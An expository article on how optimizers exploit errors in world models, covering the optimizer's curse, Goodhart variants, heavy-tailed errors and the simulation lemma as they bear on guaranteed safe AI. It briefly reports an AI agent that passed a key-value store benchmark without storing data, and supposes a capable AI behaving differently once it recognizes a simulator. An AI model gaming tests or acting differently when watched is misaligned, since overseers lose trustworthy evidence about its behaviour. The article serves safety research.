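# How optimizers exploit errors in the world models they are verified against

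## World models, optimizers and proofs about a model

A world model describes what will happen after each action an agent might take. Some are equations that an engineer wrote, and others are neural networks fitted to recorded data. People plan, train and test inside them because trying things out in the world is slow, costly or dangerous. Usually a computer compares many options inside the model and keeps the one with the best score. Any process that searches for high scores in this way is an optimizer, including route planners, learning algorithms, simulated evolution and automated proof searches.

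Model exploitation occurs when the winning option gets its score from an error in the model, so the score does not hold in reality. Roboticists were already writing about the problem in the 1990s. It also became a question for AI safety when *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse et al., 2024) proposed that developers give powerful AI systems safety guarantees that hold relative to a world model. Any error in the model carries over to such a guarantee, and a powerful AI system may itself be a very strong optimizer.

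### A robot choosing a route

*Principles of Robot Autonomy*, a textbook by Gammelli, Lorenzetti and colleagues (2026), works through a small planning problem. An agent must travel from one point to another on a map of eight points, and each link between points has a cost. The map could be the ground floor of a care home where a robot delivers medicines, with the costs as travel times in minutes. The robot takes 11 minutes to reach a junction. From there, the main corridor leads to the ward in 8 minutes, while a back corridor has three legs of 2, 3 and 2 minutes. The planner picks the back corridor because the whole trip takes 18 minutes that way, compared with 19 by the main corridor and 22 by a third route.

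The map, with its travel times, is the world model. Suppose its only mistake is listing 3 minutes for the middle leg of the back corridor, where a heavy fire door makes the robot take 6. The trip then takes 21 minutes. The planner calculated correctly but still chose the slower route, because the mistake made that route look faster than it is.

Theorists describe problems of this kind as Markov decision processes, and a few terms from that framework are indispensable. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, such as the robot's position. An *action* is one of the things the agent can do in a state. The *transition model* gives, for every state and action, the probability of each possible next state. T stands for the true transition model, the one that holds in the world, and T' for the world model's version of it. A *policy*, written π, is a rule that picks an action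 in each state. A *reward* is a number that scores each step; the robot might get −1 for every minute until it arrives. The *discount factor* γ, a number between 0 and 1, shrinks a reward once for every step of delay, so that with γ = 0.9 a reward of 10 two steps from now counts as 8.1. The *return* is the sum of the discounted rewards:

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

Because outcomes usually depend partly on chance, planners compare policies by their expected return, J(π). Without discounting (γ = 1), the back corridor has a return of −18 under T' and −21 under T, while the main corridor has −19 under both. An optimizer that works inside the model can maximize only the return under T', but the care home wants a high return under T. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* (2026) bases its formal definition of exploitation on this kind of reversal, in which T and T' rank two policies in opposite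 orders.

### Models written by hand and models learned from data

Engineers build a simulator by hand by writing equations for how the state changes, with terms for things like mass and friction. A computer then steps those equations forward through time. These simulators tend to go wrong where the engineers simplified or forgot something, as in the fire door example.

A learned model is built from experience instead. In Gammelli and colleagues' basic recipe, the robot first runs some ordinary policy in the world and records each state, the action it took and the state that followed. A learning algorithm then adjusts a function so that it predicts the recorded next states as closely as possible. This doesn't require anyone to understand the physics, such as the friction of the floor. But the recordings cover only what the robot happened to do, and Dalrymple and colleagues warn that many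 machine learning methods are confidently incorrect in novel situations.

Both hand-written and learned world models are widely used. Engineers write models by hand for aircraft controllers and epidemic forecasts. The survey *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026) describes recent robotics work that replaces costly physical trial and error with practice inside learned simulators.

Yu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?*, count at least six different things now called world models, including programs that generate plausible video of the future. They distinguish a broad definition, which covers anything that predicts or generates future states, from a narrow one, which requires the model to predict what would happen if the agent took a given action. A model can do well at the first task and badly at the second. Zou (2026), in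 *What Today’s “World Models” Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a model that has learned that poor visibility and collisions tend to occur together. That correlation is not enough for an engineer who must vouch for a vehicle and needs to know how its safety changes when visibility drops or a sensor degrades. The narrow definition is the one that matters for optimizers, because they keep trying actions that nobody usually takes.

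### Wrong objective, wrong model, poor search

The care home can also end up with a bad route when the map's travel times are all correct. Suppose the back corridor runs past the bedrooms and the staff don't want a robot there at night, but the reward depends only on travel time. The robot takes the back corridor, arrives in 18 minutes as predicted, and wakes the residents. A more accurate map would not help, because the error is in the objective. An optimizer that scores well because its objective is wrong is reward hacking, which can happen even in a perfect world model.

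In the fire door example, by contrast, the reward is for a quick delivery, which is what the staff want, and only the prediction is wrong. This is model exploitation, and stating more carefully what the staff want would not have prevented it.

The search can also be bad. The textbook's algorithm works backward from the destination and considers longer and longer routes. If a programmer stops it at routes of three steps, it returns the main corridor at 19 minutes and never finds the 18-minute route on the same map. More computing time fixes this, but a better search helps only if the model is right about the options it finds. In the building with the fire door, the route mapped at 18 minutes really takes 21, so the planner that stopped early sends the robot by the faster route.

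Real cases often mix the first two failures. In *Reality Is the Final Verifier*, Krentsel, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) describe an AI agent whose task was to speed up a key-value store, a program that keeps data under names and returns them on request. The agent's version ran about six times faster and passed every correctness test, but it did not store the data. The benchmark's values followed a predictable pattern, so the program regenerated them when they were requested. The written requirements did not say that a store must keep what its users put in, which is a fault in the objective. The test data were also predictable in a way that real data are not, which is a fault in the model of the environment. Krentsel and colleagues call these the requirement gap and the model gap, and they use "reward hacking" for the exploitation of either. Separate names are still useful because the two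 faults need separate fixes, in this case an added requirement and more realistic test data.

### Chance and ignorance

A world model can be correct and still leave outcomes uncertain. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (Kwiatkowska, Norman and Parker, 2021) describes a robot on a grid of six squares. In one square, the command to go east moves the robot east with probability 0.6 and leaves it where it is with probability 0.4. If those are the true probabilities, the uncertainty is due to chance, and more study would not make the next move predictable. A planner that uses these probabilities has no error in them to exploit.

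If nobody knows whether the figure is 0.6 or 0.3, the uncertainty is instead due to ignorance, and a few hundred trials would remove most of it. *Decision-making under uncertainty* (Badings, Simão and colleagues, 2023) illustrates the difference between chance and ignorance with a car. If the car is accelerated repeatedly with the same force, it will not reach exactly the same speed each time. This variation is chance, or aleatoric uncertainty. If the car's mass is only known to lie between 950 and 1,050 kilograms, that is ignorance, or epistemic uncertainty, and weighing the car would reduce it. Formal modelling represents chance with transition probabilities and ignorance with a set of candidate models, any of which might be the true one.

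A Bayesian handles such a set by assigning each candidate a probability and revising the probabilities as data come in. But someone who knows only the range of the car's mass has no grounds for calling one value more likely than another, and may prefer to keep the range without attaching probabilities. Economists and philosophers call uncertainty without probabilities Knightian uncertainty.

*Epistemic Deep Learning* (2025) cites doubts in recent work about whether chance and ignorance can be cleanly separated in large learned models. The distinction is still useful, even if rough, because model exploitation depends on what the modellers do not know. A model that accurately represents a lot of randomness may leave an optimizer less to exploit than a precise model that is wrong.

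### What a proof about a model establishes

Verifying a system means showing, by proof or exhaustive calculation, that it has some property. *Towards Verified Artificial Intelligence* (2016) lists the inputs as the system, a model of its environment, and the property in formal language. The answer is yes or no, and some tools add a certificate that others can check. For the robot on the grid, a typical property is that it reaches its goal within 10 steps with probability at least 0.8, whatever policy it follows. The technology works in practice, and the survey *Probabilistic Model Checking* (2025) cites a long-term project that put mobile robots into offices and care homes.

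The result concerns T'. In the square where T' gives a move east a 0.6 probability of success, the probability that the robot gets away within three attempts is 1 − 0.4³, or about 0.94, so "at least 0.9 within three attempts" is a theorem about the model. If the floor is wet and the true probability of success is 0.3, the robot's chance of getting away within three attempts is 1 − 0.7³, or about 0.66. The theorem still holds for the model, but anyone who relies on it to schedule deliveries will be late about a third of the time.

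This worry is smaller for ordinary software. *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2016) points out that programmers verify code against a fixed and known model of the machine, whereas a robot's designer knows its surroundings only in part. A proof can rule out every violation of the requirements inside a model, but whether the model has left something out depends on the world, so more proofs cannot settle it. Krentsel and colleagues argue that adding detail only raises the same question about the larger model, though they allow exceptions where the subject is small and closed. For example, a model of a circuit that adds two 8-bit numbers can contain all 65,536 pairs of inputs. A proof then settles whether the logic is right, but does not cover what happens when the chip overheats.

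### The three parts of guaranteed safe AI

Dalrymple and colleagues want to extend this method from circuits and robots to powerful AI systems in general. They use the term "guaranteed safe AI" for a family of approaches with three components. The *world model* describes how the AI system's outputs affect the world. The *safety specification* is a mathematical statement of which effects are acceptable. The *verifier* checks whether the system meets the specification, relative to the world model. It produces a guarantee that others can audit, ideally a proof and otherwise a bound on the probability of failure.

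Dalrymple and colleagues require that it be possible to satisfy a safety specification completely, so that the pressure to optimize can stop. By contrast, an optimizer can pursue a reward without end if the reward has no ceiling. "Reach the ward within 20 minutes" is a specification that can be fully satisfied, but a robot following a certified route can still break it if the world model is wrong. On the care home's map, the back corridor takes 18 minutes, so the verifier certifies that route. In the building, the trip takes 21 minutes, and the robot misses a limit it would have met by taking the main corridor.

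The proposal therefore depends heavily on the world model, which must cover every future effect that bears on the specification. Where feasible, the model should be a sound overapproximation, meaning that it allows every outcome that can occur and possibly some that cannot. It must also handle both Bayesian and Knightian uncertainty. Dalrymple and colleagues rank the ways of getting such a model by how much safety each would provide. A trained black-box simulator ranks near the bottom, causal models fully audited by human experts rank higher, and models formally verified as sound abstractions of the laws of physics rank higher still. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) includes world models with formal guarantees in its research agenda but describes them as still challenging to construct.

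No one in this debate expects the world model to be perfect, and Dalrymple and colleagues argue that a guarantee can account for its errors. Under their formula, if the model is wrong with probability at most ε at each step, a policy that provably meets its specification in the model over n steps will meet it in the world with probability at least (1 − ε)ⁿ. For ε = 0.001, that bound is about 90 percent over a hundred steps and 37 percent over a thousand. The arithmetic is correct, but ε has to hold for the steps the policy actually takes, which an optimizer chose from a great many because they scored well in the model. Much of the dispute over guaranteed safe AI is about whether any ε small enough to be useful still holds after that selection.

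## The optimizer's curse and Goodhart's law

The care home's map had one mistake, which made the back corridor look too fast. Suppose instead that the map has small errors everywhere, which make routes look too slow as often as too fast. The prediction for any given route is then right on average, but the prediction for the route the planner picks is still too optimistic, because the planner is more likely to pick a route when an error makes it look faster than it is. James Smith and Robert Winkler named this the optimizer's curse in a 2006 paper on decision analysis, the practice of scoring an organization's options before it commits to one.

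### The theorem and its proof

Ben-Haim (2019), in *Lecture Notes on the Optimizer's Curse*, sets out the result for n options. Option i has a true value vᵢ, which nobody knows, and an estimated value uᵢ. The estimates are unbiased, which means that for each option the possible errors average out to zero. The decision maker takes the option with the highest estimate, option k. The disappointment is uₖ − vₖ, the estimate minus what the option is really worth, and the theorem is that

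E[uₖ − vₖ] ≥ 0.

To prove it, let j be the option that is truly best. Since k has the highest estimate, uₖ ≥ uⱼ. Since j is truly best, vⱼ ≥ vₖ. Together these give

uₖ − vₖ ≥ uⱼ − vₖ ≥ uⱼ − vⱼ.

Option j is the best one whatever the estimates are, so its error still averages zero, and the left-hand side must average at least zero. The blog post *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* (2019) gives the same proof and adds that the average is exactly zero only when the truly best option is certain to be chosen. The proof doesn't require the errors to be normal or independent of one another.

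This is consistent with every estimate having been unbiased to begin with, because unbiasedness describes an estimate before anyone has seen the data. An estimate chosen because of how it turned out may still be biased. *The Significance Filter, the Winner's Curse and the Need to Shrink* (van Zwet and Cator, 2020) gives this explanation for published research findings.

### How large the disappointment is

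Suppose every option is truly worth zero and each estimate has an independent normal error with a standard deviation of 1. The winning estimate is then just the largest of n random draws. *Order statistics for normal distributions* (2022) gives the exact integral for its expected value:

E[uₖ] = n ∫ x Φ(x)ⁿ⁻¹ φ(x) dx,

where φ is the standard bell curve and Φ(x) is the probability of a draw below x. The integral comes to 0.56 for two options, 0.85 for three and 1.54 for ten. For larger numbers there is a shortcut, (0.2069 ln(ln n) + 0.942)⁴, from *Accurate approximation of the expected value, standard deviation, and probability density function*. It gives 3.24 for 1,000 options and 4.87 for a million. A planner that compares 1,000 worthless plans should therefore expect to find one that looks more than three standard deviations better than it is. Going from a thousand plans to a million adds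 only another 1.6, because large normal errors are so rare.

Expected disappointment is greatest when the options' true values are equal. If three options are worth −Δ, 0 and Δ, a larger Δ makes it more likely that the best one is chosen, and the disappointment shrinks. The 2006 paper understated how much remains because of an error in its simulation model. *Correction to "The Optimizer's Curse"* (Smith and Winkler, 2007) revises the expected disappointment from 0.22 to 0.54 for Δ = 1 and from 0.05 to 0.21 for Δ = 2. Ben-Haim's notes still reproduce the old figures.

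Errors that all the options share bias the chosen option's estimate less. In another of Smith and Winkler's examples, two options are equally good, and each estimate is equally likely to be too high or too low. The option with the higher estimate is chosen. If the errors are independent, at least one estimate is too high 75 percent of the time, so the chosen option is overestimated that often. If the errors always agree, it is overestimated only half the time, and the bias disappears. Similarly, if a world model's battery drains too slowly in every simulated plan, all the forecasts are wrong, but the error does little to favor one plan over another. The optimizer gains more from errors that affect only some plans.

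*The optimizer's curse*, a post on a statistics blog, stresses that the fault is in the forecast, not the decision. If all the plans are worth zero, the planner loses nothing by taking the one with the top score. The error matters when somebody relies on that score, for example to promise a delivery time or to certify that a plan meets a safety limit. *Valuing Winners* (2026), a paper on choosing among treatments after an experiment, distinguishes the gap between the winner's estimate and its true value from the gap between the winner's estimate and the true value of the best option. A safety certificate depends on the first gap.

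### Shrinking the estimate

Smith and Winkler's remedy is to treat an estimate as evidence about the value and to combine it with what was known beforehand. Suppose the true values of options of this kind follow a normal distribution with mean m and variance τ², and each estimate adds an independent normal error with variance σ². The estimates then have variance τ² + σ². Their covariance with the true values is τ², because the true value is the only part the two have in common. For normal variables, the best prediction of one from the other is a straight line whose slope is the covariance divided by the variance, so

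E[vᵢ | uᵢ] = m + [τ² / (τ² + σ²)] (uᵢ − m).

If the true values and the errors both have a standard deviation of 1 and m is zero, the formula halves every estimate. The best of 1,000 estimates then averages 3.24 × √2, or about 4.58, and the plan with that estimate is worth 2.29 on average. In the earlier case, where every plan is worth zero, τ is zero and the formula correctly shrinks every estimate to zero.

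The corrected figures are not subject to the curse. Each one is the average true value of an option given the estimates, and the planner chooses using those same estimates, so the choice adds no information that could bias the result. An ordinary unbiased estimate is right on average for a given true value, which the planner does not know.

When all the errors have the same spread, however, the formula moves every estimate toward m by the same proportion and leaves their order unchanged. The planner chooses the same plan but has a more realistic forecast for it. If some estimates are noisier than others, shrinking can also change which option wins. Even when the plan stays the same, the better forecast is useful for verification, because a plan required to be worth at least 3 would pass with the original estimate of 4.58 but fail with the corrected estimate of 2.29.

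The correction also depends on the prior, the assumed distribution of true values. A planner who believes that τ is 2 when it is really 1 will multiply by 0.8 instead of 0.5, forecast 3.67 and still get 2.29. Ben-Haim objects to the Bayesian remedy by asking where these distributions are supposed to come from. *Crossvalidation and the Disappointed Optimizer* points out that people's priors are generally wider than the truth, so some of the bias usually remains. The spread of 1,000 scores shows roughly what τ² + σ² is, but the planner has to compare scores with real outcomes to find out how much of that is error.

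According to *Valuing Winners*, common ways of removing the bias also make the estimate more variable, sometimes so much that an experimenter can no longer tell whether the winning treatment is worth adopting.

### Checking the winner in a second model

The analyst can also remedy this without a prior by splitting the data into two independent sets, choosing an option with the first and forecasting its value with the second. The errors in the second set had no influence on the choice, so they average zero for the chosen option, as for any other. Machine learning researchers do this when they keep a test set apart from their training data.

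The method works only if the second set of estimates is unbiased, and estimates from a fitted model often aren't. In *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin (2026) studied the use of algorithms to assign refugees to cities, which published work had estimated would raise employment by 22 to 75 percent. They built an artificial version of the problem in which no assignment could do better than a random one. When they applied a published evaluation method to that data, it still showed gains of around 60 percent.

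Splitting the data does not solve this. To avoid fitting noise, learning algorithms usually pull their predictions toward zero where data are thin, so two models trained on different halves of the data will be biased in the same places. A policy that benefits from the bias in one will score well in the other. Bastani and colleagues construct examples where the false gain is arbitrarily large, even with randomly assigned treatments, a split sample, and a model that is accurate, stable and well calibrated on held-out data. They found 55 recent papers in *Management Science* that reported gains from such policies, and 53 of them had evaluated the policy inside a model. One of the refugee-matching teams has since confirmed its gains with a method that does not rely on a model.

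The same is true of simulators. Running a simulator again on the same plan gives the same wrong answer, so averaging repeated runs doesn't reduce the error. The error does vary from one plan to another, and the theory of Goodhart's law describes the problem in terms of that variation.

### Four kinds of Goodhart effect inside a simulator

The economist Charles Goodhart observed in 1975 that statistical regularities tend to break down once someone uses them for control. The best-known wording is the anthropologist Marilyn Strathern's: "When a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure." Most writers on AI apply the law to badly chosen objectives. It also applies to world models if the measure is the return a policy gets in the model and the goal is its return in the world. *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways in which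 optimizing a measure can break its connection to the goal.

*Regressional* Goodhart is another name for the optimizer's curse. The measure equals the goal plus noise, so selecting for a high measure selects partly for noise. If a simulator gets the friction of each patch of floor slightly wrong at random, the route that scores best will tend to be a good one that also crosses patches where the errors help it. Manheim and Garrabrant consider this effect unavoidable for any inexact measure. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a theory paper on agents that are part of the world they reason about, calls it the easiest of the four to beat, since Bayesian correction deals with it.

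*Extremal* Goodhart occurs when optimization leaves the range in which the measure was accurate. Suppose the benefit of driving a robot at speed x is x − x²/10, but engineers have only observed it at speeds between 0 and 1. In that range, the straight line benefit = x is never off by more than 0.1. An optimizer allowed any speed up to 10 picks 10, where the line predicts a benefit of 10 and the true benefit is zero. The best speed is 5, with a true benefit of 2.5. In this example the model was too simple, but in other cases the world follows a different rule outside the observed range. Manheim and Garrabrant's example is the relationship between wind speed and height, which changes above the atmospheric boundary layer. A simulator that has only the lower rule may be accurate for ordinary wind turbines and wrong for the extremely tall one that a search over designs would select. Shrinking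 the scores is little help in such cases, because data from the ordinary range do not show how large the error will be outside it.

The *causal* kind arises because the optimizer's own actions change the relationship. A planner with an accurate map of wind speeds puts all its windmills on the windiest site, and the windmills slow the wind. Simulators have this weakness when they replay recorded conditions that an agent's actions would alter. For example, robots trained on last month's corridor traffic would all crowd into whichever corridor had been empty. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) simulates a recommender system whose suggestions gradually change what its user likes, and finds that optimizing the system's measure too far can cause harm. It concludes that testing such systems on fixed datasets is not enough. A world model that correctly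 predicts the effects of actions avoids the problem, which is another reason to insist on the narrow definition of a world model.

*Adversarial* Goodhart requires a second party with different aims. If hospitals buy whichever robot controller scores highest in a public simulator, a vendor can search for the simulator's faults and build a controller that exploits them. Even mild selection by the hospitals will then favor that controller, because the vendor has already done the searching. A sufficiently capable AI system could do the same on its own by recognizing the simulator and behaving differently there. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) reports experiments in which language models were optimized against an imperfect learned reward. The experiments were not expected to capture this effect, because the models of the time were too weak for adversarial strategies. The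 paper warns that its results might stop holding once models become capable of them.

### Light and heavy tails

Regressional Goodhart seems mild by comparison when errors are normally distributed, because very large errors are then very rare. With a shrinkage factor of one half, each extra point of score adds, on average, half a point of real value, so a harder search still finds better plans.

A distribution has a heavy tail if the probability of exceeding x falls more slowly than any exponential function of x. A normally distributed error is more than five standard deviations above its mean about once in 3.5 million draws. If the probability of an error above x is instead 1/x², doubling x only cuts the probability to a quarter.

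To see what difference this makes, suppose half of all plans are worth 0 and half are worth 1, and the planner keeps only those whose score exceeds a threshold t. A plan worth 1 gets through if its error is above t − 1, while a worthless plan needs an error above t. The average true value of the plans that get through is therefore

P(error > t − 1) / [P(error > t − 1) + P(error > t)].

| Threshold | Normal error, standard deviation 1 | Exponential error, P(error > x) = e⁻ˣ | Heavy-tailed error, P(error > x) = 1/x² for x ≥ 1 |
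|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | 0.87 | 0.73 | 0.80 |
| 3 | 0.94 | 0.73 | 0.69 |
| 5 | 0.99 | 0.73 | 0.61 |
| 10 | over 0.999 | 0.73 | 0.55 |

With normal error, the extra luck a worthless plan needs to pass becomes rarer as the threshold rises, so almost every plan above a high threshold is truly good. With heavy-tailed error, an error of 10 is nearly as likely as an error of 9. A very high score is then evidence of a large error but almost no evidence about the plan, so selecting beyond a moderate threshold loses the earlier gain, and the average value of the selected plans falls back toward 0.50. Exponential error is the borderline case, where raising the threshold helps at first and then makes no further difference.

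Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove both outcomes in general for errors independent of the true value. If the error is heavy-tailed and the true values have a sufficiently lighter tail, then as the threshold rises, the average true value of the selected options returns to the average of all options, which they call "catastrophic Goodhart". If the error's tail is light enough and true value has no upper limit, the average true value of the selected options grows without limit. The paper is about learned rewards, but the proofs assume only that the score is the sum of a true value and an error, so they also apply to returns predicted by a world model.

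Keeping a policy close to ordinary behavior does not necessarily help either. Developers of language models often penalize the trained model for its KL divergence from the original, a standard measure of how much two probability distributions differ. Suppose a policy acts as before, except that about once in t cases it produces an outcome whose error is around t. Its average score rises by about 1 for any t, but if the errors are heavy-tailed, the KL divergence shrinks toward zero as t grows. Kwa and colleagues conclude that some policies have an enormous score, almost no penalty and no more true value than the original model.

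How far one can safely select also depends on the tail of the error distribution. El-Mhamdi and Hoang estimate the limit from the correlation ρ between score and true value across all options. For thick-tailed errors, their rule of thumb is that keeping a smaller fraction than √(1/ρ² − 1) can be counterproductive. At a correlation of 0.99 that fraction is 14 percent, and keeping only the top 1 percent would require a correlation of 0.99995. For normal errors, they find that the score remains informative down to a fraction of about exp(−1/(2ε²)), where ε² = 1/ρ² − 1. At the same correlation of 0.99, that fraction is roughly one in 50 billion. A correlation measured on ordinary cases is very little evidence of which limit applies.

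The available measurements concern reward models. Kwa and colleagues examined the scores that two open reward models gave to tens of thousands of texts and found them mostly consistent with light tails. Errors in world models that predict many steps ahead may have heavier tails. If an error grows by a random factor at each step, the final error is a product of many random factors, and such products tend toward a lognormal distribution, which is heavy-tailed.

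### Errors that depend on the true value

Light-tailed errors do not guarantee that a reward model can withstand strong optimization. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* found that true performance declined under strong optimization, which should not happen if errors are light-tailed and independent of the true value. Kwa and colleagues think that the independence assumption fails. They also show that if only mediocre options have errors, even normally distributed ones, nearly all of the highest scores belong to mediocre options.

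Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, drop the assumption. Let true value and error be jointly normal with mean zero, variances a and b, and covariance c. For options that score above a high threshold t, the average true value is then about

[(a + c) / (a + b + 2c)] t.

When c = 0, this coefficient is the shrinkage factor again. Majka and El-Mhamdi assume that true values vary more than errors do, which keeps the coefficient positive, so more selection still increases true value. Without that assumption, the coefficient can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, it is −0.25, and each extra point of score lowers true value by a quarter point. In their heavy-tailed example, large errors occur mainly where the true value is low, and selection drives the true value to its minimum, well below where it started.

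Experiments from 2026 show similar patterns. *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards* (2026) uses a stronger evaluator's score as a substitute for true value. When the training reward is heavy-tailed, the evaluator's score at first rises with it and then falls. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) study the simplest optimizer, which generates N candidates and keeps the one with the highest score. At N = 64, about half the winners come from the top 1 percent of scores, so errors confined to that region can decide the outcome while barely affecting any average. Their theory for true values within a fixed range matches the three columns of the table: the winner's true value goes to the top of the range with normal errors, levels off with exponential-type errors and returns to the starting average with heavy-tailed errors. If errors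 are largest where true value is low, even normal errors can make the result worse than a random pick.

Gui and colleagues found that declines were uncommon on real answers from language models. Across 65 combinations of task and reward model, the only failures were in code generation. In a separate test on mathematics problems, they gave one reward model only the answer, without the question. Accuracy then peaked at 4 candidates instead of 64, and by 256 candidates it had fallen six percentage points from its peak.

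A test may also use too few candidates to reveal a decline in true value. In simulations by Gui and colleagues with up to 512 candidates, true value peaked and then fell under the heaviest-tailed errors. Under errors with a milder heavy tail, it was still rising at 512, although the theory predicts that it eventually falls there too. They prove that results from a finite pool of candidates can't guarantee that true value will keep rising in a larger pool. A simulator that has held up against a search over 500 plans may therefore fail against a search over 500,000.

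## Why accuracy on typical cases does not bound the error on chosen actions

Developers usually judge a world model by its average error on held-out test cases. That average can be low even when the model makes large errors in a few places, and an optimizer is most likely to find its highest scores in those places. The error on the plan it chooses can therefore be much larger than the average.

### A thousand plans, ten of them badly predicted

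Suppose a planner compares 1,000 plans whose true value is zero. The world model scores 990 of them with a normal error of standard deviation 1. The other ten involve something the model predicts poorly, such as a wet floor, and their errors have a standard deviation of 10. The errors are independent and average zero, and nothing marks the ten plans as different.

A common summary of accuracy is the root-mean-square error, which is the square root of the average squared error. Over all the plans it comes to

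√[(990 × 1² + 10 × 10²) / 1,000] = √1.99 ≈ 1.41.

By that measure, the model looks only slightly worse than one with a standard deviation of 1 everywhere.

The planner picks the plan with the highest score. Among the 990 well-predicted plans, the top score averages about 3.24. Each of the ten badly predicted plans has a 0.627 probability of scoring below 3.24, which happens when its error is less than 0.324 standard deviations. All ten score below 3.24 with probability 0.627¹⁰, or about 0.009, so the planner picks one of them about 99 percent of the time. The largest of ten normal draws averages 1.54 standard deviations, so the winning score is about 15.4. The plan is worth zero, so the planner has overrated it by about eleven times the root-mean-square error.

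If every plan had an error of standard deviation 1.41, the root-mean-square error would be the same, but the ordinary optimizer's curse would inflate the winner's score by only 4.6. The uneven model also gets worse much faster as the search grows. With a million plans in the same proportions, 10,000 are badly predicted, and the winning score rises to about 38 even though the root-mean-square error is still 1.41.

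A small test may miss the problem. If someone checks 50 random plans against reality, there is about a 60 percent chance that the sample will include none of the ten, and the measured error will then be about 1.

Average error can also be a poor predictor of planning success. *Not All Errors Matter* (Wang, Fan and Huang, 2026) compared 55 world models of a grid world where the parts of the state that mattered to the task were known. Planning success had a rank correlation of −0.25 with total prediction error and −0.84 with error on the parts that mattered. Two models whose total errors differed by 1 percent led to success rates of 97 and 37 percent.

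Average error can also make a model look worse than it is. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (Dann, Mansour and Mohri, 2026) gives the example of a television showing static in the background. A simulator that ignores the static predicts the scene badly but may value every policy correctly.

### The optimizer chooses its own distribution

A test error is an average over the data distribution, which describes how often each state and action occurs in the test data. The error that matters after planning is an average over the states and actions that the chosen policy visits. Write e(s, a) for the size of the model's error when the robot takes action a in state s, d_data(s, a) for the share of the test data at that state and action, and d_π(s, a) for the share of the policy's steps there. Then

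error under the policy = Σ d_π(s, a) e(s, a)

= Σ [d_π(s, a) / d_data(s, a)] d_data(s, a) e(s, a)

≤ C × Σ d_data(s, a) e(s, a) = C × test error,

where C is the largest value of the ratio d_π / d_data. The second line multiplies and divides by the same quantity, and the third replaces every ratio by the largest one. Theorists call C a concentrability coefficient.

Suppose the care home staff check the map against a log in which one step in 1,000 passes through the fire door. The map is wrong by 3 minutes at the door and correct everywhere else, so its average error on the log is 0.003 minutes per step. The planner then sends every five-step trip through the door, which makes it one step in five. The ratio of these two frequencies is 200, so the bound allows an average error of 0.6 minutes per step. The actual error equals this bound, since the robot loses 3 minutes on every trip.

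The same bound applies to the thousand plans if e is the squared error. A test of all the plans gives each a weight of 1/1,000, while the planner puts all its weight on one plan, so C is 1,000. The squared error of the chosen plan is therefore at most about 1,990, and its error at most about 45. The actual error of 15 is well within that limit, but the limit is about 32 times the measured error of 1.41, which makes it too loose to be much use.

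If the policy visits a state and action that never occur in the data, the ratio divides by zero and C is infinite, so the bound permits any error. The model may still be right there, but the test gives no evidence either way. *Long-Horizon Model-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning Without Explicit Conservatism* (2025) describes a finer measure that directly compares the model's error under the policy with its error under the data. This measure is never larger than C and can be much smaller if the model generalizes well, but computing it requires knowing the model's errors on the states and actions the policy visits.

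Missing data limit every method that learns from a fixed dataset. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) cites a proof that the amount of data needed to find a nearly optimal policy grows in proportion to the value of C for the best policy. If that value is infinite, no algorithm can guarantee a better result than the policy that collected the data.

A simple optimizer also needs more than coverage of the best policy. It maximizes predicted return and could settle on any policy in its search space, so C has to be small for all of them. According to *Bridging Offline Reinforcement Learning and Imitation Learning* (2021), most earlier theory assumed a limit on the ratio for every policy. *Statistical and Algorithmic Foundations of Reinforcement Learning* (2025) notes that this requires a highly exploratory dataset. A robot that has only followed sensible routes doesn't produce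 such a dataset.

### The simulation lemma

The density-ratio bound concerns the error at a single step, but a plan usually has many steps. The simulation lemma, which Kearns and Singh proved in 2002, is the standard result on how these errors add up. By this lemma, a world model that is nearly right about every action in every state is also nearly right about the return of every policy, with an error bound that grows with the planning horizon.

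Let δ be the largest total variation distance between T and T' over all states and actions. This distance is the amount of probability that the model assigns to the wrong next states. If rewards are known and lie between 0 and 1, then for every policy π

|J_T(π) − J_T'(π)| ≤ γδ / (1 − γ)².

If the model's rewards are also off by up to r per step, the bound increases by r / (1 − γ). The factor 1 / (1 − γ) is called the effective horizon, and the δ term grows roughly with its square.

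Lobel and Parr (2024), in *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma*, found the best possible version. At each step, the model and the world agree on at least 1 − δ of the probability, so after t steps they still agree on at least (1 − δ)ᵗ. This is the same expression as in the guarantee that Dalrymple and colleagues propose. In the worst case, the rest of the probability earns a reward of 1 in one version and 0 in the other, which makes a difference of at most γᵗ[1 − (1 − δ)ᵗ] at step t. Summing over all steps gives

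|J_T(π) − J_T'(π)| ≤ 1/(1 − γ) − 1/(1 − γ(1 − δ)).

The older proof adds δ to the total probability of error at every step, even after the total exceeds 1. With δ = 0.01, the two bounds are as follows.

| Discount factor γ | Highest possible return | Original bound | Tight bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 49.7 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 9,990 | 909 |

The error reaches the tight bound in a simple case. A robot earns a reward of 1 for every step it stays upright, and at each step it has a 1 percent chance of falling and never getting up. With γ = 0.99, a simulator that leaves out falls predicts a return of 100, roughly double the true return of about 50.

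The lemma covers every policy, so it holds no matter how much the optimizer searches. Lobel and Parr also show that the policy that is best in the model falls short of the truly best policy by at most twice the bound, because the model may undervalue the truly best policy by the full bound and overvalue the chosen one by as much. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* uses the tight version to calculate how far ahead an agent can safely plan.

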